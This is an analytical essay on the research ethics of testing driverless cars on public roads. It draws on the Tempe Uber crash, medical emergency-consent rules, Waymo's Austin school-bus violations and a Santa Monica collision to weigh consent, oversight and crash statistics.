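Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Benefit*, argue that companies testing driverless cars on public roads are experimenting on everyone the cars encounter. They think road testing fits the definition of research in the Common Rule, the main US regulation for federally funded research on people. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge.

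They also apply the Belmont Report's ethical principles, which underlie the Common Rule. Respect for persons normally requires consent. Beneficence requires researchers to minimize harm, but companies that keep their data secret leave competitors to rediscover the same dangers. Justice requires a fair division of burdens and benefits, and in road tests bystanders bear risks while the company gains most of the knowledge.

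Millar and Heppner reach a similar view by comparing driving software with vaccines. They point out that even during the Covid-19 pandemic, people would have thought it grossly irresponsible to release a vaccine widely before testing its safety. They call a technology safety-critical if using it poses significant risks to people's physical or mental wellbeing, whether or not its makers think of it as a safety system. They propose three principles from medical research for such technologies. They spell out only one of them for Tempe, but we can infer what all three would have changed there.

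Informed consent would require a company to tell people that they are in an experiment, explain its purpose and foreseeable risks, and give them a meaningful chance to opt out. In Tempe, a useful warning would have said that the car might not anticipate people crossing away from a crosswalk and might rely on its operator to brake in an emergency. A sign with this warning might have made Herzberg wait. But she had no home address, so leaflets delivered to homes would not have reached her, and she could have opted out only by avoiding the street.

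Warnings can also shift the burden onto the people at risk. In *Autonomous vehicles and the ethical tension between occupant and non-occupant safety*, Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2020) criticise developers who tell pedestrians to be lawful and considerate around driverless cars. They think such advice can leave pedestrians with the blame that used to fall on drivers.

The standard-of-care principle would have changed the most. Medical researchers generally may not withhold an established, effective treatment to test a new one. Millar and Heppner regard Volvo's collision avoidance system as the standard of care on that road, so Uber should have left it on. Volvo's system did conflict technically with Uber's, but Uber solved this within nine months by changing its radars' frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system's braking commands would take priority. The principle would therefore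 have delayed the tests but not prevented them.

The same principle could extend to the second operator, whom Uber had removed months earlier. The principle is harder to apply to a car with no factory safety system and nobody inside. The obvious standard for such a car is a careful human driver, which is much vaguer than a braking system with a test record.

Drug companies report serious side effects to regulators, a practice called adverse-event reporting. Millar and Heppner suggest that such reports could trigger a halt to testing once harm passes an agreed threshold, and could inform the public about risks. Crash reports alone probably wouldn't have stopped Uber, because nothing in its record suggested that the cars were dangerous to pedestrians. In the 18 months before Herzberg's death, its cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test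 car, and in two a passer-by vandalised it. In the other two, the test car hit a bent bollard and a parked car respectively.

Reports of near misses and of the operators caught using phones would probably have revealed more. Goedicke and colleagues want companies to share detailed data on near-crashes and on disengagements, in which the automation stops driving or a person takes over. But the NTSB mentions the criticism that, when disengagement reports are compulsory, a company can improve its figures by letting the system keep driving in riskier situations.

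### Objections

The legal argument is weaker than the ethical one. Goedicke and colleagues accept that the Common Rule does not bind most road testing, because the federal government doesn't fund it. They are also unsure whether a passer-by is a "human subject". The definition covers a living person about whom an investigator obtains information through an intervention, which can include manipulating the person's surroundings. Uber's sensors obtained information about Herzberg, but it is debatable whether driving down a public street manipulates anyone's surroundings.

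A company might also say that it is developing a product, not contributing to general knowledge, especially if it keeps its results secret. This argument might help it avoid the legal definition of research, but the secrecy makes the ethical problem worse, because bystanders would bear the risk without sharing in what the company learned.

Goedicke and colleagues reply that road tests raise the same ethical issues whether or not bystanders count as subjects, because the research exposes them to risk either way. This seems right, but exposure to risk is enough to show only that bystanders can demand reasonable care, as anyone endangered by an activity can. Showing that they should also have a say in whether the tests go ahead requires a further argument.

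Another objection is that new human drivers also learn on public roads, and nobody asks pedestrians whether they mind. This shows that exposing bystanders to a learner is not wrong in itself. But a human learner already knows what a pedestrian is and that people cross in odd places. Her mistakes also endanger only the people around one car, while Uber kept 40 test cars in Tempe, all with the same system. And she has to pass a test before she can drive alone, whereas Arizona did not require Uber's system to pass any test. So Herzberg could have accepted learners on the road in general and still objected that no public body had examined Uber's system.

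Supporters of testing can add that human drivers are dangerous. The NTSB told the Senate that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018 and that most of these deaths were directly linked to human error. These deaths are a good reason to develop the technology, but not to remove safeguards from a test car.

The most practical objection is that no company could obtain consent from every passer-by. On one day in June 2018, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists near the crash site, and Uber's 11-mile test loop included downtown Tempe. Goedicke and colleagues agree that individual consent is not feasible, but point out that medical researchers already have a procedure for studying patients they cannot ask for consent.

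### How medicine studies people who cannot be asked

A patient whose heart has stopped cannot consent to a trial of a new way to restart it, and her family may not be there to decide for her. The Common Rule lets an ethics board waive consent only if the research poses minimal risk, as Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E* explains, and many emergency trials pose more. *Research Without Consent* (2003), an article in an emergency medicine journal, reports that resuscitation research in the United States had nearly stopped for almost four years when new federal rules took effect in 1996. Researchers then did not use those rules often.

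One of them is a regulation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), 21 CFR 50.24, which FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II 61 FR 51498* (1996) describes as a "narrow exception" to individual consent. The current text is in the eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*. An institutional review board, which is an ethics committee for research on people, may approve a trial under these main conditions:

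- The patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and researchers need evidence about what works.
- Consent is not feasible, because the patients are too ill to give it, treatment cannot wait for a representative, and nobody can tell in advance who will need it.
- The treatment may benefit the patients directly, and its risks are reasonable given their condition.
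- Researchers could not practicably carry out the trial without the exception.
- Researchers try to reach a legal representative, or failing that a relative who can object, while there is still time to treat the patient.
- They consult representatives of the communities where the trial will happen and from which the patients will come.
- They publicly disclose the plans, risks and expected benefits beforehand, and the results afterwards.
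- An independent data monitoring committee oversees the trial.
- Researchers tell the patient or family about the trial as soon as they can, and that the patient may leave it.

The company or institution running the trial also needs separate authorisation from the FDA, as UCSF's *Research in Emergency Settings* notes.

The regulation requires community consultation but not community consent, and it does not say how much opposition should stop a trial. WCG, a company that reviews research, overstates the requirement by writing that the exception applies when the community "agrees" to the study.

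One of the best-known trials under the exception tested PolyHeme, a blood substitute made from human haemoglobin. Between 2003 and 2006, Northfield Laboratories tried it on badly bleeding trauma patients in several American cities. Ambulances did not usually carry blood, so crews gave some patients PolyHeme and others salt solution. Hospitals publicised the trial beforehand, and anyone who wanted to opt out could wear a blue bracelet saying so. The bracelet protected only people who had heard of the trial and were willing to wear it every day.

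Patients in the PolyHeme group could keep receiving it for up to twelve hours after their injury, even in hospitals where donated blood was available. In 2006 the bioethicists Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson argued that this stage did not qualify for the exception, because donated blood was a satisfactory treatment. More patients died in the PolyHeme group than in the comparison group, though the difference could have been due to chance, and the FDA never approved the product. The bioethicists' complaint closely resembles the one about Uber and Volvo's brakes, because both sets of experimenters withheld an existing safeguard from people who had not agreed to do without it.

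### The same conditions on a public road

A robotaxi test does not meet the emergency condition. Herzberg was healthy enough when she crossed the road, and the car itself was the threat to her life. The regulation concerns the health of the particular people in the trial, not of the population, so human driving does not count as the unsatisfactory treatment even though it kills tens of thousands of Americans a year.

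The condition that consent be infeasible is only partly met. A company cannot know in advance who will step into the road, and it has no time to ask when someone does. But most pedestrians are conscious and competent, so the company could at least ask people who live or work along a fixed route. The number of people makes this difficult, but that is a weaker reason for not seeking consent than a patient's incapacity.

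Tests like Uber's also fail the condition of direct benefit. An experimental treatment may save an emergency patient, but a pedestrian gains nothing from meeting a test car unless it is already safer than the car it replaces. Goedicke and colleagues propose data sharing partly to make up for this, because it would bring safety improvements sooner to the people who bore the risk.

Companies could learn some of the same things without exposing the public, but Goedicke and colleagues think some road testing is irreplaceable. They mention a Google car that met a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom, which nobody would have thought to simulate. Jaywalking is far more predictable, so Uber could have tested its software on the kind of dummies it used to train operators. Thatcham Research recreated the Tempe crash on a closed course.

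A company has no time to contact a relative in the second before a collision. It could tell people afterwards that they had been in a near miss, since the car records it, but it would first have to identify them from video, which would intrude on their privacy.

A company could meet the conditions on consultation, disclosure and monitoring. It could consult residents, cyclists, disability groups and services for homeless people, who might not be represented at a public meeting. It could publish its routes and the known limits of its software before testing, and its results afterwards. An independent committee with access to video of the operators and the power to stop the tests might have discovered their phone use, which Uber's managers seldom checked for.

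The blue bracelet would not work on the road, because a test car has to avoid everyone, whether or not they have opted out. Borenstein and colleagues consider the related idea of having pedestrians and cyclists carry sensors that make them easier for cars to detect. They object that this would be intrusive, that people would forget the sensors, and that designers might come to rely on them, which would endanger anyone without one. Collective refusal would be more realistic, such as letting a neighbourhood keep test cars off its streets.

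The emergency exception therefore could not have justified Uber's tests, but its safeguards could help a public body decide whether to authorise such tests on everyone's behalf. Goedicke and colleagues think that approval by properly informed public authorities can achieve much of what community consultation is meant to achieve. Arizona's authorities were not properly informed, because the state did not require an application from companies that tested with an operator in the car. The NTSB recommended that the state require one, including a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts review it before granting a permit. When the board adopted its report in November 2019, Arizona had not changed its requirements, and other companies could still test there as Uber had.

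## Austin school buses, 2025 to 2026: a remote worker's wrong answer and a refused request

Waymo's cars in Austin, Texas, have no safety operator, so a car that needs human help has to request it. During the 2025–26 school year, these cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. In one case, the car stopped correctly and drove on only after a remote worker gave it wrong information. The school district asked Waymo to suspend its service while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo refused.

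An American school bus signals a stop with flashing red lights and a stop arm, a small stop sign that swings out from its side. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped while the signals are on, because a child may be about to cross the road.

### Nineteen violations and a request

Waymo's software has features that keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way. Waymo gave this explanation in a filing to the regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), and dated the first known case to 22 September.

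On the same day, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped at a side street and then drove around the front of a school bus, close to children getting off. A news report about it led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, to open an investigation on 17 October. In the *ODI Resume* (2025) announcing the investigation, NHTSA considered it likely that similar incidents had already happened, given that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

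Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and the company installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November it also wrote to reassure the Austin school district. In their reply on 20 November, the district's lawyers counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, five of them after Waymo's reassurance (Austin ISD, 2025). In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

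Those five violations don't show that the completed correction failed. The district's videos of all 19 violations date from 14 November or earlier, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo was still updating its fleet on that date. But the district could reasonably conclude that Waymo had reassured it too early.

The letter demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it had finished deeper software changes and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped or planned to, but did not tell it to stop.

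Waymo "refused to cease operations", according to a district spokesperson quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. When the company announced a recall on 5 December, it repeated that it would not suspend service and said it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

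### The recall and what followed

Waymo's recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo owned all of them and had already updated them, so the recall documented the fault without changing how any of the vehicles drove.

The fault may not explain every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, but the district's police had cited the company 20 times by 1 December, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving*.

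The violations continued after the recall. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin district had documented 23 violations by late January 2026 and had repeated its request. Atlanta's schools, which had recorded nine since May 2025, made a similar request. On 23 January the NTSB, which had investigated the Tempe crash, opened an investigation into the Austin incidents. It later added an incident from 25 March (Talk 1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, 2026).

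On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Opening a query is not a finding that the remedy failed, but NHTSA said it opened this one because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was fully installed, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

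NHTSA's statement is hard to reconcile with the published counts. Austin recorded 19 violations before the correction was complete, and only a handful of later ones are public. Either NHTSA left out many of the early violations, or it knows of later ones that the public doesn't. The agency marked its total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a secondary account of the filing. Parents in Austin therefore can't tell how often the cars passed buses after Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

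### Waymo's defence

Waymo points out that none of these incidents involved a collision, and it wrote in its recall report that a car passing a bus could still detect and avoid people. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News he was confident that Waymo's cars did better around school buses than human drivers, and noted that the Austin district had recorded more than 10,000 violations a year by humans.

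The lack of collisions is welcome, but it is weak evidence of safety. If one illegal pass in twenty hit somebody, a terrible rate, there would still be about a 29 per cent chance of seeing no collision in 24 passes.

The comparison with human drivers may well be right, but two totals can't establish it, because Austin has far more human drivers than Waymos. A fair comparison would use how often each kind of driver passes a stopped bus after meeting one. Waymo says its cars handle thousands of such encounters a week across the country, but it has not published a rate for Austin. On 3 December 2025 NHTSA (2025) asked the company how many times each of its cars had met a stopped school bus, and the answer would supply Waymo's half of the comparison. Waymo's safety board looked at rates for human drivers before it decided on the recall, so the company presumably has an estimate of the human rate.

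### Twelve January, step by step

The best-documented incident happened at about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026. The account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that draws on video. A school bus was heading west on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes each way. It had stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The weather was clear and it was daylight. Then:

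1. A Waymo with nobody inside approached from the opposite direction and stopped. No other vehicle had yet stopped for the bus.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right.
5. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
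6. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Six vehicles passed the bus, and only one was a Waymo. This supports the company's point that human drivers often break this law. But the Waymo had been obeying the law until a remote worker gave it a wrong answer.

The car's perception partly worked, since the car stopped and the prompt shows that its software had detected a possible school bus. It's still troubling that the software needed help with a bus that had its lights on and two stop arms extended in clear daylight. After the answer came, the software also didn't treat the stop arms as a reason to stay stopped.

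The prompt was badly designed. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so "No" could mean that either answer was no. If the agent could reply only "Yes" or "No", they also couldn't report that the picture was unclear.

The NTSB has not explained why the agent said "No" or what the agent could see. The picture may have been poor, or the agent may have looked at the wrong vehicle. The agent may also have thought the bus wasn't loading because cars were driving past it. Transmission delay is an unlikely cause, because the stop arms were out before the prompt and still out after the answer, and Waymo puts the median one-way delay to its American centres at about 150 milliseconds.

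The rule that let the remote worker's answer prevail seems the easiest part to fix, because a wrong "No" can send the car towards a child, while a wrong "Yes" only keeps it waiting until the bus folds its stop arms. Waymo could let the car act on a "Yes" at once but require a second agent, or the car's own cameras, to confirm a "No".

In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should not treat stopping as safe in itself. They collect cases in which driverless cars stopped when uncertain and got in the way, including one that reportedly obstructed an ambulance near a fatal shooting in Austin. At a school bus, though, the law already requires the surrounding traffic to wait, and the wait is usually short.

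The failure on 12 January also differs from the one Waymo described in its recall. The recalled software moved cars on because it calculated that they were blocking the bus, whereas in January the car moved on after an agent's answer. Fixing the first fault perfectly would not necessarily have prevented the second. NHTSA had already told Waymo on 3 December to describe the role of remote assistance and the criteria for letting a car proceed past a stopped bus.

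The NTSB's findings were still preliminary in September 2026. CBS News reported that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report in early 2027. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that it could take up to 24 months.

### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. It published these numbers in *Advice, not control* (2026), a blog post written while Congress was asking about the company's remote workers. The agents answer requests from the cars but do not watch them continuously, and Waymo says its software can use or reject their advice.

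The agents work from four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Only an American group called the Event Response Team, which handles crashes and other safety incidents, can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that about half of the agents are in the Philippines.

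Waymo's figures imply one agent for about 43 cars. If each agent helps one car at a time, at most 70 cars, or 2.3 per cent of the fleet, can get help at once, so the agents can't be driving the whole fleet remotely. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026), a post on an advocacy site, cites the ratio as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. It adds that Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three cars.

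But the ratio doesn't show how often the cars ask for help, because a request may take very little time. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, or 340 miles per agent hour. If a typical request took one minute, the agents could answer about one for every six miles driven. That is the maximum, since it assumes the agents are never idle, and the true rate may be far lower. The maximum is close to Cruise's reported rate of one request every four to five miles.

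### The Markey investigation

Waymo could settle the matter by publishing the number of requests, but it has declined to. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent questions to Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Aurora, Motional, May Mobility and Nuro. None of them would disclose how often remote workers intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

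The report criticises Waymo in particular for using remote assistants in the Philippines. No other company in the survey uses them overseas. Waymo requires these workers to hold a local driving licence but not an American one, and Markey's office objects that traffic rules differ between countries. The median delay is also longer, at about 250 milliseconds each way.

Delays at the other companies that gave figures averaged between 100 and 300 milliseconds each way, and May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. According to the report, research suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. An agent identifying a stationary bus can tolerate more delay than one steering a moving car, who needs a nearly live picture. The companies also say that their cars are often designed to stop safely if they lose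 contact.

Markey's office uses the incident of 12 January to challenge the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. This is its best argument, because Waymo's car followed a wrong answer that the bus's signals contradicted. The report is less convincing when it suggests that a missing licence or a slow connection might explain the mistake. The agent was in Michigan, so neither of Waymo's overseas practices applied, and moving every job to the United States would not have prevented the error. The prompt was also about what the agent saw, not what Texas law required.

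Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and is drafting legislation, according to Axios. At the time of his report, no federal standard covered the workers' qualifications, their number or the delay.

### Is an adviser a driver?

Waymo says its agents advise and do not drive. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, it described an agent's information as "just one additional input". Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, replies that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer, but whoever presses it is driving. He thinks an agent who tells a car the colour of a traffic light performs part of the driving task. On his view, a Waymo arguably drops to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it gets help, then returns to Level 4.

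The agent in Novi was assisting, under the test that Shi and colleagues propose. The agent's answer went into the software that interprets the scene, and the car still planned its own path and worked its own pedals. A pedal acts directly on the car's motion, and this difference weakens Koopman's analogy.

But the difference matters less when a car needs only one fact before it moves. The agent's "No" set the car moving almost as surely as pressing the accelerator would have. If the car was at Level 2 for those seconds, a human should have been watching the road the whole time and correcting the car, which Waymo's agents don't do. Shi and colleagues would also want somebody monitoring the car, because the agent's advice could override what the car had detected.

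Koopman's more useful point is that the public needs to know whether the car and the remote worker are safe together. Calling the worker an adviser or a driver does not answer that. But the label affects who needs a licence and who can be held legally responsible, which may be why companies care about it.

### Who was in control

The recalled software responded to the need to keep out of the bus's way, which is a sensible reason to wait when a city bus is pulling out from the kerb. But at a stopped school bus, the reason to wait is that a child may be crossing, and Texas lawmakers had already decided that the child's safety matters more than keeping traffic moving. Waymo's software gave the bus's progress priority over the children's safety, though nobody at the company seems to have intended that.

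On 12 January the agent was the only person in the exchange who could keep the car stopped. Because the car was already stationary, the agent had time to decide, which the safety operator in Tempe did not. But the Tempe operator would have had a full view of the road if she had looked up, while the agent had not been following the car and had to judge an unfamiliar scene on request. The bus driver knew that the signals were on but had no part in the exchange.

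Waymo's managers had control over a longer period. They knew about the fault by October, and they could change every car's software or withdraw cars from service at certain hours. The recall report records which committee decided what, and when. This is considerably better than Uber in 2018, and is the kind of record Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask for.

The city mails each ticket to the vehicle's registered owner, Waymo LLC. Bot Mutiny puts the fine at $300, so 20 tickets would cost about $6,000. That may deter a human driver, but not a company of Waymo's size. If a child had been hurt on 12 January, Waymo could have pointed to the agent's mistake. The agent would have been partly to blame, but Waymo chose the prompt's wording and decided how much one answer should count.

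### A request without a veto

A child waiting for a school bus is not competent to give informed consent. Parents usually decide for their children, but a parent in Austin could not keep Waymo's cars off the street where the bus stops. She could drive her child to school if she had a car and the time, but the child would still share the road with the same robotaxis.

The school district was therefore the closest thing the children had to a common representative. It ran the buses, recorded the violations with its own cameras and knew when students would be in the road. Its request was also limited, and would have let Waymo carry passengers for almost sixteen hours of each school day and all day at weekends.

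The refusal shows that the district could object but could not withhold permission. A relative who objects in time can keep a patient out of an emergency trial, but the district objected on behalf of thousands of children and the cars kept operating. In November the district said it was evaluating its legal remedies, and in January it was still exploring them.

Waymo had some good reasons to refuse. It believed it had fixed the fault, and passengers who couldn't summon a Waymo might have travelled with human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally. The district's condition was impossible to meet as written, because nobody can guarantee that a driver will always obey the law, and the district gets no such guarantee from human drivers.

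These reasons became weaker in January, when it was clear that the cars were still passing buses. Limiting service was also a familiar precaution for Waymo, which chose to do so in 2026 while it worked on remedies for two other faults. It tightened its weather limits because cars might enter flooded roads (NHTSA, 2026) and restricted freeway driving because they might enter closed construction zones (NHTSA).

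A public authority with a wider remit than a school district could order a short halt to robotaxi service when a district presents evidence of repeated violations, and lift it once the company shows that its correction works. The district, as the children's representative, could then obtain a binding decision without judging its own request. This case doesn't justify giving every district a veto over robotaxis, because a district represents its students, not passengers or other road users, and neighbouring districts could impose conflicting hours.

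No authority ordered a halt in Austin. NHTSA knew of the district's request by 24 November 2025 but opened its query into the remedy almost a year later, after the next school year had begun. In Atlanta, the school district urged its bus drivers to take extra care whenever they saw a Waymo near a scheduled stop.

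## Santa Monica, 2026: whether lower risk makes consent unnecessary

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Her injuries were minor. Waymo said that an attentive human driver would have hit her much harder, and presented the crash as evidence of the value of its safety systems. If robotaxis injure fewer people than human drivers do, asking pedestrians for permission may seem pointless, because anyone who refused would be turning down extra protection.

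### The collision

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report, draws on video from the Waymo and from a school surveillance camera. At about 8:30 the car dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school, then turned left and headed north on 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went towards its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked and struck her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb.

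A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road. Fire department responders checked the girl and released her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026).

In NHTSA's slightly different account, the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, with several other double-parked vehicles, other children and a crossing guard nearby. Either way, a driver could have guessed that a child might step out. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car drove with appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time. That investigation and the NTSB's were still open in June.

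The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended about 40 feet before that point. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car had probably been speeding moments earlier. That is possible, but the NTSB has not said so, and the car could also have accelerated gently from 15 to 17 mph after leaving the zone.

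### Fourteen miles per hour

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the company's car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. At 14 mph a car has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6 mph, so the difference would matter a great deal to a child.

The 14 mph figure comes from a computer model. According to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026), it was the company's older model, which represents a driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the hazard. This is a stricter standard than the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or looking at a phone. But the model mainly estimates when such a driver, already traveling at 17 mph on 24th Street, would react once the danger appears.

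Waymo's researchers recognise that this is only one part of safe driving. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) distinguishes avoiding a conflict from responding to one that has begun, and uses the attentive-driver model to test the response.

A rough calculation shows how much the first half could matter in Santa Monica. If every driver brakes equally hard, at about 7 metres per second squared, and the girl appears at the same distance from the car each time, braking about 0.3 seconds sooner accounts for the difference between hitting her at 14 mph and at 6 mph. Under the same assumptions, if the Waymo had been doing 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, and had reacted exactly as it did, it would have stopped before reaching her. Stopping from 15 mph takes less distance than slowing from 17 to 6 mph (15² is 225, while 17² − 6² is 253).

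A human who had slowed down would also have done better than the one in Waymo's comparison. With the model driver's slower reactions, a human approaching at 15 mph would have hit the girl at roughly 8 to 11 mph, and one approaching at 12 mph would have stopped in time or hit her at about 2 mph. A slower car would also have given her more time to get clear. She needed very little, because she came from the car's left and had crossed most of its width when its right front corner hit her.

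The calculation ignores the time brakes take to build up force, and the speeds are approximate. It also doesn't show that most drivers would have slowed to 12 mph. Many parents drive past schools faster than that, and Waymo's car may well have been safer than theirs. Still, the company's claim depends on which hypothetical driver it compares the car with. The car did better than an attentive driver would have at the same speed, but possibly worse than a careful driver who had already slowed down.

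In June 2026 Waymo and TU Delft published a newer model, the Reference Driver. Waymo (2026) describes it as a "careful and competent" driver who can anticipate risks and avoid entering a conflict. Applying it to the Santa Monica crash, starting when the car turned into 24th Street, would be a better test than the 14 mph comparison, particularly if someone outside Waymo chose how cautious the driver should be near a school.

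### Injuries per million miles

One crash can't show whether robotaxis are safer overall. The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, which publishes its mileage and crash records. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. The company compares its injury crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places:

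| Injury crashes | Waymo | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo per million miles | Humans per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involving pedestrians | 7 | 93 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 93% fewer |
| Involving cyclists | 9 | 65 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 86% fewer |
| Involving motorcyclists | 8 | 43 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 82% fewer |
| All | About 180 | About 1,020 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The girl in Santa Monica is presumably one of the seven pedestrian cases. Seven is a small number, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. Even if Waymo was lucky, its true rate is very probably below 15 such crashes over that distance.

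These figures extend peer-reviewed work by Waymo's researchers. Waymo's *New Study* reports that their 2025 study of 56.7 million miles found 92 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer with cyclists. An earlier study of 7.1 million miles found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes of all kinds. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25 million miles. It found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers generally and 90 per cent fewer than for people driving recent models, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference.

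To build the human benchmark, Waymo takes police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It then adjusts for injury crashes that people never report to the police, which a federal study puts at 32 per cent of the total. About a third of the expected injuries in the table are therefore estimates. Without this adjustment, the reductions would still be about 89 per cent for pedestrian crashes and 80 per cent for cyclists.

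Other differences are harder to remove. Public mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The figures exclude freeways, from which California barred Waymo's cars in November 2026. They also combine many versions of the software, so the average could hide a fault introduced by one release, like the one behind some of the Austin school bus violations. The published categories don't separate children from adults.

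The main independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund. It covers only crashes that a typical driver would report to the police. Over nearly 50 million miles to the end of 2024, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. Waymo's rate was therefore 68 per cent lower, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

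The overall crash reduction varied a lot between cities. Carrier Management (2026) reports that it was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than human drivers', though the sample was small. The study's analysis was independent, but the crash reports and mileage both came from Waymo. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), so no comparable study is possible for its main rivals.

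Another problem, according to Jang (2026) in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint covering all companies that report to NHTSA, is that the car had no passengers to injure in about half of driverless crashes. Jang estimates that this explains about 42 per cent of the gap between robotaxis and human drivers in the share of crashes that injure somebody. Waymo replies that its airbag crashes, which don't depend on whether anyone is in the car, fell by a similar amount. Empty seats are also a poor explanation for the pedestrian and cyclist figures, because those people are outside the car, as the girl in Santa Monica was when an empty car hit her.

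### What the mileage shows about deaths

The same record can't yet show whether robotaxis kill fewer people than human drivers do. American drivers have about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, human drivers would be expected to have three or four fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. A fleet exactly as deadly would have two or fewer about a third of the time, by chance. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so the right benchmark for city streets could be higher or lower.

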